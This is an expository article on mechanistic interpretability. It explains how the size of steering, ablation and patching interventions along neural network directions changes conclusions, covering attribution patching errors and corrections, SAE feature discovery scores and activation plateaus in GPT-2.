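# How intervention size changes conclusions about what neural network directions do

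## Directions, interventions and how their size is measured

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a neural network's internal states carry and how later parts of the network use it to produce outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) traces the field to work in the 1980s in which Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network can spread one concept over many units. Much current work on language models therefore looks at directions instead of single units. A direction is a vector in the space of a network's internal states that researchers think stands for a concept, such as formality, or drives a behaviour, such as refusing a request. To test a direction, they change the internal state along it while the model runs and observe the output.

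The test doesn't specify how far to move the state. Two researchers can move the same model along the same direction by different amounts and reach opposite conclusions, without either making an experimental mistake. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports on five directions, including one for eagerness to use tools. Moderate steps along that direction made the model perform worse. With larger steps, the output became badly formatted, and then the model settled into a new, stable way of behaving. Someone who stopped at the moderate steps would report that the direction does damage, while someone who tried only the large ones would report that it switches on a different behaviour.

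### Activations and directions

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each. That list is the activation at the token's position. It changes from layer to layer, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the change within one layer as two additions:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

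x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The attention block brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward block processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running vector, the residual stream, which every later block takes as input. A researcher can intervene in the same way, by adding a vector to the residual stream.

Zhang and colleagues leave normalisation out of these equations for simplicity, but it matters for intervention size. Most models rescale the vector to a standard length before each block receives it. Doubling both the activation and the step added to it therefore leaves the block's input unchanged, so for the next block, a step is large or small relative to the activation.

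The most common way to find a direction is the difference of means. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, wrote 50 pairs of prompts for each of five traits, with one prompt in each pair high in the trait and the other low, and subtracted the average activation on the low prompts from the average on the high ones. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) tries this method, principal component analysis (which finds the line of greatest variation), mean-centring (which subtracts a general average activation) and probes (simple classifiers trained to tell two kinds of input apart).

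Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) supply directions without labelled examples. An SAE is trained to rebuild an activation as a sum of a few feature directions. Each feature's direction is its column in the decoder, the part of the SAE that rebuilds the activation. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) divides this column by its length and adds multiples of the result.

A direction that detects a concept well may not control it. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) identifies 15 model-concept pairs in which the direction separates positive from negative examples but pushes the output the opposite way when added. Different directions can also produce the same behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath prove that, for steps small enough for a linear approximation to hold, infinitely many vectors have the same effect as v, because adding a vector along which the output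 has zero slope doesn't change the effect. They also compared difference-of-means directions with principal components in two models. The angle between the two vectors exceeded 120 degrees in one case, but the resulting behaviours differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations in every case. That agreement counts as equivalence only if each vector also moved the behaviour away from the unsteered model's, since steps too small to have any effect would also produce matching behaviours.

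### Four interventions

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation h:

h′ = h + αv

The researcher chooses α, so the step can have any size and either sign.

Ablation removes an activation's component along a direction. For an activation h and a direction v of length 1, the result is h′ = h − (h·v)v. A common variant replaces the projection h·v with its average instead of zero. In both cases, the activation determines the size of the change. If h is orthogonal to v, ablation to zero changes nothing, even if adding a multiple of v would strongly affect the output.

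Activation patching replaces the activation, or only its component along v, with the one the model produced on another input. The choice of the second input determines the size of the intervention.

Taking the gradient changes nothing in the model. The researcher computes how fast the output would change per unit of movement along v, starting from the unmodified activation. Venkatesh and Kurapath write the resulting approximation as

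output(α) ≈ output(0) + αJv

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the activation. The error grows roughly with the square of α while α is small. Attribution patching uses the same derivatives to estimate, without running them, what many patches would show.

### Units of size

A steering coefficient alone gives little indication of how large a step is. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* measured the average length, or norm, of the residual stream as 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model, so it used coefficients up to 1,000, 400 and 10 respectively. A coefficient of 10 is 29% of the norm in the Llama model and 0.6% in the Qwen model.

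Norms also vary within a model. They grow with depth, as *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows for the small model Gemma 2 2B. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) adds that they grow with model size, although researchers conventionally report raw coefficients. In one model in *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the norm rose from about 75 at layer 22 to about 188 at layer 24, so the same coefficients pushed two and a half times harder at the later layer. The paper attributes the breakdown of its steering results there to this difference. A reader who didn't know the norms would mistake the breakdown for a property of the layer.

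The size of a step can be expressed in several ways. For example, suppose we add 10v to an activation of norm 100, where v has length 1 and is at right angles to the activation. Suppose also that the projection on v has a standard deviation of 2 over ordinary inputs. The table gives the size of this step in each unit, both at this site and at two others, one with longer activations and one where the projection naturally varies less.

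| Unit | Calculation | Norm 100, deviation 2 | Norm 250, deviation 2 | Norm 100, deviation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient | α | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Share of the norm | step ÷ norm | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| Natural standard deviations | step ÷ deviation | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Angle | arctan(step ÷ norm) | 5.7° | 2.3° | 5.7° |

The raw coefficient also depends on the length of v. If v were an unscaled difference of means with length 4, the same step would have a coefficient of 2.5. The angle formula holds only for a step at right angles to the activation. A step parallel to the activation, for example, lengthens it without changing its direction.

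Several recent papers report intervention size as a share of the activation norm. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) multiplies the coefficient by the average length of its behaviour vectors at a layer and divides by the typical residual norm there. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses each token's own norm instead, and sweeps the share from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The choice between a layer average and a token's own norm matters because norms can differ greatly between tokens. In the Qwen model of *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, the layer average of 1,577 came from tokens in the prompt, while tokens in the model's reply averaged about 840. A coefficient of 1,000 was therefore 63% of the average norm in the prompt and 119% in the reply. Methods that rotate an activation within a plane report an angle instead, and those that blend it with an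 edited version report a blending weight.

*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) offers some evidence that interventions in different models should be matched by their share of the norm. A coefficient of 60 in a Qwen model and one of 2 in a Llama model both amounted to about 14% of the norm and produced the same qualitative effects.

An intervention equal to a modest share of the activation norm can still be unusually large, because activations may vary very little along the chosen direction. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) studied fear-related directions in a model that handles images and text. At the layers it steered, the norms were 244 to 391, but the average activations of the two classes were only 33 to 59 apart. An intervention of one full norm would have been about seven times that distance, so the study measured interventions in multiples of the distance instead.

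*Rule vs. Consequence* also checked its step against natural variation, and found 94.2% of the steered activation's coordinates within three standard deviations of their usual averages. This check can miss a large step, because a step spread over thousands of coordinates can be small on each one and still be many standard deviations long along v, the quantity in the third row of the table. The share of the norm compares a step with what the next block receives, while natural standard deviations compare it with how much activations ordinarily vary. Reporting both seems sensible given these cases, but it is not an established standard.

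Neither unit determines what strength to use. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no link across 50 behaviours between how far apart the positive and negative examples lay and how well steering worked. According to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), the choice of strength "remains largely heuristic".

### What a study may be asking

Write r(a) for the change in some output measure, say the log-odds that the model refuses a request, when the activation moves by a along v. This is the response curve. Suppose, purely for illustration, that on one input

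r(a) = −0.2a + 0.02a²

and that the projection on v is 4 for this input, with a natural standard deviation of 2 as before. Five reasonable studies of the direction would then report the following.

| Question | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What is the slope at the natural state? | r′(0) | −0.2 per unit |
| What happens if the direction's contribution is gone? | r(−4) | +1.12 |
| What does a naturally occurring change do, here two standard deviations? | r(4) | −0.48 |
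| What does a strong push do, here ten standard deviations? | r(20) | +4.00 |
| What is the average effect over a range, here steps from 0 to 20? | mean of r | +0.67 |

Judging by the slope, the removal and the natural change, v works against refusal, but judging by the strong push, it produces refusal. A step of 10 would have exactly no effect. The average doesn't resolve the disagreement, because it depends on the range of steps, and over steps from 0 to 10 it is −0.33, with the opposite sign. (A full study would also average over inputs. Global sensitivity analysis, a branch of statistics, builds its indices on variation over such ranges.) The claim "This direction causes refusal" is therefore neither true nor false until the researcher says which of these quantities it refers to, over which inputs and at what size.

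Several parts of a real network may do the same job, which a single curve does not show. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws the usual distinction that ablation suggests a feature is necessary on the inputs tested, while steering suggests it is sufficient in a given context. But ablating one feature changes little if others carry the same behaviour, which is why *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of a model's personas, preferred steering. Steering can mislead too, because an added vector may bypass the earlier computation that would normally produce the feature. Successful steering therefore does not establish that the model ordinarily produces the behaviour in that way.

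*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests these questions separately, using function vectors, which are directions that carry a task. One test patches in the model's own activation to see whether that state is sufficient at the chosen layer. Another adds the function vector at a strength calibrated to work well. The paper then rescales the vector to the size of a natural change, the difference between the model's activations on correct and on shuffled prompts, to see whether the effect survives. The controls are random directions and another task's vector, all set to the calibrated vector's length. If they worked equally well, the effect would come from the vector's length rather than its direction.

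### Matching causal claims to evidence

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the fullest argument for stating such questions in advance. They start by observing that sentences like "this head mediates the behaviour" or "this feature controls the capability" are causal claims, and that causal inference already has tools for stating such claims exactly. They argue that a researcher should name the estimand (the precise quantity that would settle the question), the class of interventions that could measure it, and the equivalence class (the set of explanations that the available evidence cannot distinguish).

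They then sort evidence on the three-rung ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with refusal as their example. The lowest rung is association, where a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse. The second is intervention, where changing the activation changes how often the model refuses under the tested conditions. The third is the counterfactual, a claim that the model would have refused a jailbroken prompt in one particular run if the activation had been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next, and even evidence from the right rung may fit several explanations.

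Steering is on the middle rung. Joshi and colleagues accept that v can be used to influence the behaviour if the output distribution varies with α. They deny that this makes v the internal variable the model uses to compute the concept, because v may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut. To support the stronger claim, they would want the effect to hold for other kinds of input and to stay specific to the concept. Ideally, interventions on v would also combine in the expected way with the model's other computations.

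Their distinction between local sensitivity and global importance is the most relevant to step size. A gradient, or the effect of deleting one token, describes a single input under a particular baseline and perturbation method. A claim about the model's general behavior needs an average over a stated distribution of inputs, an explicit intervention, and a check that other baselines give similar results. "Local" here refers to a single input, but it can also refer to a tiny step, and the two senses are independent. Averaging a gradient over a million prompts does not show what large steps do, and testing a large step on one prompt does not show what it would do on others.

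Joshi and colleagues say little about intervention size. They warn that a measured effect may reflect the procedure, including "how strongly" the researcher applies it, and not the variable alone. But in their framework, an intervention of 0.1% of the norm is on the same rung as one of 100%. Their checklist for authors suggests testing robustness by varying prompt templates, random seeds and the type of ablation, but does not mention intervention size. Adding it would extend their reasoning. If the estimand is the effect of an intervention, and the intervention is "add αv", then α is part of the estimand.

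Researchers who take a pragmatic view object that success on a well-chosen practical task is what matters, not the model's inner variables. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task supports wider conclusions only if it rules out explanations consistent with success on the proxy but failure at the real goal. The pragmatic view is reasonable for someone who steers a model at one fixed strength and tests it at that strength, but it gives no reason to expect the same result at another strength.

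In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that the wording of 53.5% of the claims they could score allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. This figure is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, made the original annotations under human oversight, and when seven models rated the same claims with a fixed prompt, the share ranged from 34% to 66%. The codebook also classifies the verb "encodes" as the strongest level of causal claim, while the paper's checklist classifies it as association. Joshi and colleagues stress that the pilot measures wording, not whether the findings are wrong.

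For the invented curve above, their advice would replace "v causes refusal" with a narrower claim, such as "on this input, at this layer, moving the activation by two natural standard deviations along v lowers the log-odds of refusal by 0.48." This claim is consistent with the other researcher's observation that refusal rose after a push of ten standard deviations.

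## What a very small intervention measures

The most modest causal claim about a direction concerns the slope of its response curve at the natural state. Write M(t) for the change in output after a step of size t along the direction. The effect per unit of step is M(t)/t, and the slope M′(0) is the value this ratio approaches as t shrinks to zero. Take an invented curve:

M(t) = −0.2t + 0.5t²

The ratio of the change in output to the step size t is −0.2 + 0.5t. It equals +0.3 at a step of 1, −0.15 at a step of 0.1 and −0.195 at a step of 0.01. As the step shrinks, the ratio approaches −0.2, which is the slope at a step of zero.

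Researchers can compute the slope without taking these tiny steps. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, applies the chain rule from the output back to the activation and gives the slope exactly, apart from rounding error. A single backward pass gives the slope along every direction at every site in the network. Because this takes so little compute, researchers also use slopes to predict the effects of larger steps.

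### Forecasting a patch from a slope

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every patch. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed forecasting all the patches at once. In his example, one prompt says that John and Mary went to the store and John gave the bag to someone, while the other has Mary giving it. The output measure is the difference between the model's scores for the two names. One run on each prompt records the activations, and a backward pass on the corrupted prompt (the one that receives the patches) records the gradients. The forecast for a component is then

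(clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient

Nanda estimated that attribution patching would be 30,000 times faster than patching every attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

He justified the approximation by arguing that the change to the model should be small, since the prompts differ in only one detail and each patch replaces only one component. In practice, he found that it worked fairly well for small activations, such as the output of one head, and badly for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. He recommended using it to generate hypotheses, which researchers would then test with real patches. In this use, a missed component does more harm than a false alarm, because the follow-up patches expose only the false alarms. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two classes of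 failure that cause such misses and proposed a fix.

The forecasts are still useful. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy used them to score the connections between components and prune the weakest. This approach found the parts of a network responsible for a task better than all earlier automated methods. But a method that does well overall can still be badly wrong about particular components.

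### The size of the error

The error comes from treating the slope as constant. After the activation has moved a distance s, the slope is roughly M′(0) + M″(0)s, where M″ is the second derivative, or curvature. Adding up these slopes from 0 to t gives M′(0)t + ½M″(0)t². For a patch that moves an activation by a vector δ, the same reasoning gives

true effect = g·δ + ½δᵀHδ + remainder

Here g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The first term is the attribution-patching forecast, the second is half the curvature along δ, and the remainder accounts for changes in the curvature along the way. Halving a small step halves the first term, quarters the second and cuts the remainder to about an eighth, so the forecast's error shrinks faster than the effect.

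Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, turn this into a reliability score, the size of the curvature term relative to the forecast:

score = |δᵀHδ| / (2|g·δ|)

The invented curve has a slope of −0.2, a second derivative of 1 and no remainder.

| Step | Forecast from the slope | Curvature term | True effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.02 | +0.005 | −0.015 | 0.25 |
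| 0.4 | −0.08 | +0.08 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.3 | 2.5 |

At a step of 0.1, the forecast has the right sign, and its error is 25% of the forecast's size. This ratio of error to forecast is the score. At a step of 1, the forecast has the wrong sign. Despite the score's name, a high score means an unreliable forecast. When the score is above 1, the forecast has the wrong sign only if the curvature term opposes the slope. If the two have the same sign, the forecast has the right sign but is too small. The score uses only magnitudes, so it doesn't distinguish these cases.

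The score is proportional to the step size, so a component has no single score. For the refusal curve in the previous section, −0.2a + 0.02a², the score is 0.1a. One natural standard deviation was 2 units of a, so the score is 0.4 at two standard deviations (a = 4). It reaches 1 at five standard deviations (a = 10), where the effect was zero, and 2 at ten (a = 20), where the direction produced refusal.

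Zhang and Wang also prove limits on how far the true relative error can be from the score. The limits depend on how quickly the curvature changes along the path, which they estimated from three points on each path. With these estimates, their limit on the remainder held for 82% of the component-prompt pairs in GPT-2, where the failures were concentrated in the first layer, and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. In practice, the score can therefore be used to flag possible large errors, but it can't guarantee that an error is small.

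### Where the curvature arises

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the rest of the network, not the patched component. Their main evidence comes from neurons in the feed-forward blocks. Each neuron applies a curved function f to its input z. They compared the curvature of f, f″(z), with the curvature of the model's final output as z changes. The final output's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large across three model families, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the forecasts with f″(z) alone gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

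This evidence shows that f″(z) is a poor guide to the error, but not that the neuron contributes little to it. If G describes what the later network does with the neuron's output, the final output is G(f(z)), and its curvature is

G″ · f′(z)² + G′ · f″(z)

The neuron's own curvature is multiplied by G′, the sensitivity of the final output to that neuron. The local correction, as Zhang and Wang write it, omits this factor, which differs between neurons. This omission alone could explain the low correlation.

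Another of their results suggests that much of the error comes from the neuron's own function, f. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for patches to neurons' inputs and 4.3% for patches to their outputs. Giving a neuron the input it had on another prompt makes it produce the output it had on that prompt, so both patches have the same true effect. Unless the neurons sampled for the two kinds of patch differed greatly, most of the gap must come from approximating f by a straight line.

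The claim about the later network is safer for attention-head outputs and the residual stream, because the patched component has no such function of its own. The median error in Pythia-410M was 4.1% for heads and 45.4% for the whole residual stream, in line with Nanda's rule of thumb. The errors in GPT-2 were similar, at 5.1% and 42.1%.

### Correcting the forecast

The obvious remedy is to add the curvature term. The full Hessian would be enormous, but the correction requires only its product with δ. Zhang and Wang compute the gradient, take its dot product with δ, and differentiate the result to get Hδ. They then take the dot product of Hδ with δ to get the curvature term. The procedure took about 2.8 times as long as attribution patching, and it accounts for curvature from both the neuron itself and the later network.

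On the invented curve, the corrected forecast for a step of 1 is −0.2 + 0.5 = +0.3, which is exact because the curve has no remainder. With a remainder, the correction can do harm. Add a third term to the curve:

M(t) = −0.2t + 0.5t² − 0.3t³

The true effect of a step of 1 is now zero. The slope predicts −0.2 and the corrected forecast is still +0.3, so the correction increases the error from 0.2 to 0.3.

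Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides the path into K equal parts and recomputes the slope and curvature at the start of each. For this curve, it gives +0.075 with K = 2 and +0.012 with K = 5. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/K², as they predict.

Integrated gradients, an older method, uses only slopes, which it averages along the path from the original activation to the patched one and multiplies by the step. On the first invented curve, the slope rises steadily from −0.2 at the start to +0.8 at a step of 1, so the average is +0.3, which is the true effect. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this works for any smooth curve if the path has enough points. But the slope at the start can't be recovered from the average, and here it has the opposite sign.

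Integrated gradients takes a lot of computation when applied to components one at a time. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so using ten points per head requires 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Each task would take about 25 days on one graphics processor. A variant that moves all the components together needs less computation, but its scores mix each component's own effect with its interactions with others. The Hessian-vector correction covers all the heads in one computation.

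### How well the corrections work

Zhang and Wang tested models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were choosing the right name in sentences like Nanda's, completing facts, and continuing a span of years with a later year. One correction step reduced the median error by 72–90% for attention heads and by 56–67% for neurons' inputs. The table uses a harder measure, which is the average error on the five components with the largest true effects divided by the range of true effects.

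| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too costly |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | too costly |

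On the name task, five correction steps remove most of the error in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, one step more than doubles the error, as in the invented example with a third term. With equal computation, the five-step correction and integrated gradients tied on seven of nine tasks, and the correction did better on the other two.

The results for facts are harder to explain. On Gemma-2-2B, the two methods agree with each other to within 0.1 percentage points but miss the measured effects by about 40%, even though both should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows. More points didn't help integrated gradients on Pythia's name task either, where the error was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35. The source of this remaining error is unclear, though it probably isn't curvature.

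Such errors can push an important component far down a ranking. In GPT-2, an attention head known for detecting repeated words had a measured effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of 144. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174, which ranked the head 27th, too low for a short list of important components. One correction step raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's score of 1.32 suggested an error of 132% of the original estimate, but the actual error was 340%, because the score leaves out the error that remains after the correction step.

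Zhang and Wang suggest computing the score for every component and correcting only those above a threshold. They tested the score on 3,600 components of Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the forecasts that were off by more than 50%, but 64% of the components above the threshold were false alarms. On the name task in GPT-2, correcting only the components above 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28% of the computation.

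The corrected forecasts still cover only one component at a time. Patching several components together adds curvature terms that link them, and the method omits these terms. Most of the experiments changed only one token of the prompt. In a smaller test that swapped whole entities, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, the correction reduced the average error by 54% in GPT-2 and 59% in Pythia-410M.

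Researchers can also learn the correction from real patches. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patch a small sample of components, compare the results with the forecasts, and shift the remaining forecasts by the median error. This works because many components' errors on a given prompt have the same sign. In Gemma-2-9B, this method gave 17–26% less error than using the same amount of computation to patch the components with the largest forecasts.

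Errors are also similar across prompts. Corrections learned on other prompts removed 75–79% of the error for effects averaged over many factual prompts. An error that has the same sign across prompts does not average out, so adding prompts does not make a slope describe a large step more accurately.

### A model in which the forecasts failed

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared attribution patching with activation patching in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, two models that control robots using camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instruction, for example by replacing words with synonyms, reversing directions such as left and right, or deleting it. They then patched activations from the original instruction into the part of the model that generates movements. They measured the output with a loss that compares the model's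 prediction with a recorded demonstration.

Attribution patching's forecasts closely matched the effects measured by activation patching in GR00T N1.7 (r = 0.946), but were uncorrelated with them in π0.5 (r = 0.089, p = 0.49). The worst forecasts in π0.5 had the wrong sign. At four layers, attribution patching forecast effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while activation patching measured effects between about −0.05 and −0.35. Restoring the activation from the correct instruction was forecast to make the movement very slightly worse, but it improved it, and the change was at least 38 times larger than forecast.

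Leaving out the reversed directions barely changed the correlation (r = 0.097), though rank-order agreement rose from 0.097 to 0.251. The sign disagreement therefore doesn't explain most of the failure. For the other kinds of change, attribution patching followed the measured effects reasonably well in early layers but increasingly underestimated them in later ones.

Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects build up over the layers between the patch and the output, and that reversed directions may trigger a threshold or saturation, though they did not measure the curvature. Depth alone is an unlikely explanation, since the forecasts for GR00T were good even though its movement module has 32 layers. Rounding is another possible cause, because the models ran at the numerical precision of their public releases, which can be low for some components. Whatever the cause, a successful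 check of attribution patching in one model is not evidence that it works in another.

### Small steps along SAE features

Researchers want to rank SAE features more often than other kinds of direction, because an SAE supplies thousands of them. They usually rank the features by a discovery score, such as the correlation between a feature's activation and some behaviour across ordinary prompts. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) ask in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* whether such scores indicate what happens when someone steers or ablates the feature.

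They prove that in general the scores do not. Ordinary prompts show how the output varies along the activation differences they produce. The slope along any other direction could take any value without changing the observations. Guo and colleagues evaluated prompts in groups with the same task, answer and length, and more than 99.9% of the length of a typical steering step lay outside the space of activation differences within its group. This is almost inevitable with at most eleven prompts per group and thousands of dimensions, but studies that rank features often have few comparable prompts too.

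The gradient supplies the missing information, and Guo and colleagues checked it with a small steering test. They used four models and 380 pairs of a feature and a task. For each pair, they moved the activation in both directions by ε, a quarter of the natural standard deviation within groups, and computed the central difference:

[M(ε) − M(−ε)] / 2ε

The gradient had the same sign as this quantity in all 380 cases, and the median ratio between them was 1.000 or 1.001 in every model. Coefficients from a linear probe, which predicts the output from the feature's activation, were typically 130 to 400 times too large. In one model, half the coefficients had the wrong sign.

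The test shows that the gradients are correct slopes and that probe coefficients are not. It does not measure effects of practical size, since these steps typically changed the probability of the answer by less than 0.1%. It also does not show that the response curve is straight, because a central difference cancels the curvature term. On the first invented curve, M(1) is +0.3 and M(−1) is +0.7, so a step of 1 in either direction raises the output, but the central difference is still exactly the slope, −0.2.

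Guo and colleagues also took larger steps, again using central differences, which they note do not test the effect of steering in only one direction. At a step equal to the feature's largest observed activation, the gradient was wrong by more than half its own size for 4–24% of pairs, depending on the model and how they chose features. At five times that step, the share was 39–74%.

The size of the step also changed which feature looked most important. In 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues compared the feature with the steepest slope to the one with the largest measured response per unit of step. These were the same feature in all 28 combinations at one standard deviation, in 17 at ten standard deviations, and in 5 at five times the largest activation, where random choice would give about 3 matches.

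Ablation is a better test of the gradient's forecast because it is a finite step in one direction. When Guo and colleagues ablated single features, the gradient predicted the sign of the effect in 91–97% of the cases where there was one, compared with 17–35% for the probe. The gradient and the feature's activation must come from the same prompt, because the activation sets the size of the step. Multiplying an average gradient by an average activation omits their covariance, which in GPT-2 was larger than the product for 52% of the estimates.

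### When the local estimate is the right one

The slope is the right quantity for determining which way the output begins to move from its natural state or how sensitive it is to very small disturbances. A larger intervention doesn't measure either one better, and on the first invented curve, a step of 1 would give the wrong answer to both.

A slope used to predict the effect of a finite intervention needs to be checked at the intended size, in the same model and with the same kind of intervention. Guo and colleagues' results support using gradients to choose single features for ablation, at least in the models they studied, but not to choose features for steering at five times the largest activation.

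Screening thousands of components with gradients and then patching the most promising is reasonable, as long as some patches also go to components with small slopes. A slope near zero may mean that the component doesn't matter, but it can also mean that opposing influences cancel at the starting point, or that the activation lies on a plateau, where small changes barely affect later computation. Zhang, Zheng and Wang sample components to patch evenly from the whole ranking, including those with the smallest predicted effects. They do this to estimate the typical error of the predictions, but the same sample could also show how often a component with a near-zero slope has a substantial effect.

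## Why small perturbations often change little

A slope near zero is a poor reason to discard a direction if the output responds only after the step passes some threshold. Suppose that a step of size α along a direction gives some behaviour the probability

P(α) = 1/(1 + exp(−10(α − 1)))

At α = 0, the probability is 0.00005 and the slope is 0.00045 per unit.

| Step | Rise predicted from the slope | Actual rise |
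|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.0007 | 0.993 |
| 2 | 0.0009 | 0.9999 |

A step of 2 makes the behaviour almost certain, although the slope predicts almost no change. A researcher who ranked directions by slope would record a false negative, and one who actually took a step of 0.5 would probably do the same. Correcting for curvature raises the forecast at a step of 2 only to 0.01, although Zhang and Wang's reliability score would be 10, a clear warning. Averaging the slope at ten evenly spaced points along the path gives a forecast of 0.998, because some of the points fall on the steep part.

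In language models, a natural activation is often surrounded by a region, called the activation plateau, in which perturbations barely change later computation. The output tends to change sharply at the plateau's boundary.

### The GPT-2 experiments

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested a prediction that small disturbances should have little effect. The prediction comes from superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. So many features can't all lie at right angles, so each active feature adds a little noise along the others. In theory, a network that computes with such features must suppress this noise before it builds up over the layers, and should therefore suppress other small disturbances too.

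In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-2 ten-token pieces of web text and rotated the last token's activation after the first layer toward random directions, keeping its length fixed. They measured the effect as the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the rotation. For natural activations, the divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution had no such plateau.

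Rotating an activation by 40 degrees in a uniformly random direction adds a sideways component equal to 64% of the activation's norm. In GPT-2 small, that component is spread over the residual stream's 768 dimensions, so typically only about 2% of the norm ends up along any other given direction. The width of a plateau in random directions is therefore a bad guide to how far a researcher must move along a chosen one.

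Heimersheim and Mendel also compared directions, using the difference between two natural activations as a rough stand-in for a feature direction. The output changed at a smaller angle when they rotated an activation toward another natural activation than when they rotated it toward an artificial one. They took this as a sign that the model is more sensitive along its features, though this claim soon needed revision.

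### Stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts and moved the last token's activation after the first layer from its value in the first prompt to its value in the second, blending the two in 50 steps. They measured how far the final-layer output moved from the first prompt's output.

One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". The output stayed nearly still, jumped, and then stayed nearly still again. For a pair ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a steady rate. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the first pair lies in two stable regions with a boundary between them and the second pair in one. (They divided each curve by its final value, so a straight line indicates steady change, not large change.)

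They then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Randomly initialised models gave nearly straight curves. The jump grew steeper during training and was steeper in larger models. A steeper average could mean that more pairs straddle a boundary or that each boundary is sharper. Two-dimensional slices through the activation space of OLMo-7B showed boundaries sharpening, and some suggested that regions were splitting. If the trend holds, we will learn less about the effects of large steps from small ones in larger and better-trained models.

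It is less clear what the regions correspond to. Janiak and colleagues suggest that they reflect differences in meaning, but in their random sample, the pairs with the most gradual curves consistently shared a last token, even when the texts had nothing else in common. For example, the texts in one pair ended in "And when the" and "how much I am in the". The pairs with the steepest curves had different last tokens. After a single layer, the regions may therefore separate texts by their last token as much as by their meaning.

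The regions seem to be much larger than polytopes, the pieces of activation space within which no neuron switches on or off. Along a path between two prompts, hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign, while the output typically crossed one region boundary. Because this count uses only the two ends of the path, many of the units could have switched at the boundary itself. Janiak and colleagues saw similar regions in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

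*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) tested artificial activations made by adding up SAE features. The plateaus around these activations were less pronounced than those around natural ones, even when the researchers matched how often the features are active and the angles between them. A small perturbation can therefore look more important when a researcher applies it to an artificial activation than to a natural one.

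### A fairer comparison of directions

The claim about sensitive directions had a flaw in its baseline. The direction from an activation x toward another activation y is y − x, which contains −x. Moving a fraction t of the way gives

(1 − t)x + ty

so the step removes part of the original activation as well as adding something new. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, replaced y − x with the difference between two other activations, neither of them the one under test. They perturbed layer 6 of GPT-2 small at about two million token positions, with steps up to a length of 101. For comparison, two natural activations there are 82 apart on average.

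Directions that contained −x changed the output more than those that did not. Without −x, differences between natural activations had almost the same effect as differences between artificial activations with the same mean and covariance. Heimersheim added a note to the original report saying he was less confident in its result about directions. The new curves still typically began with a plateau.

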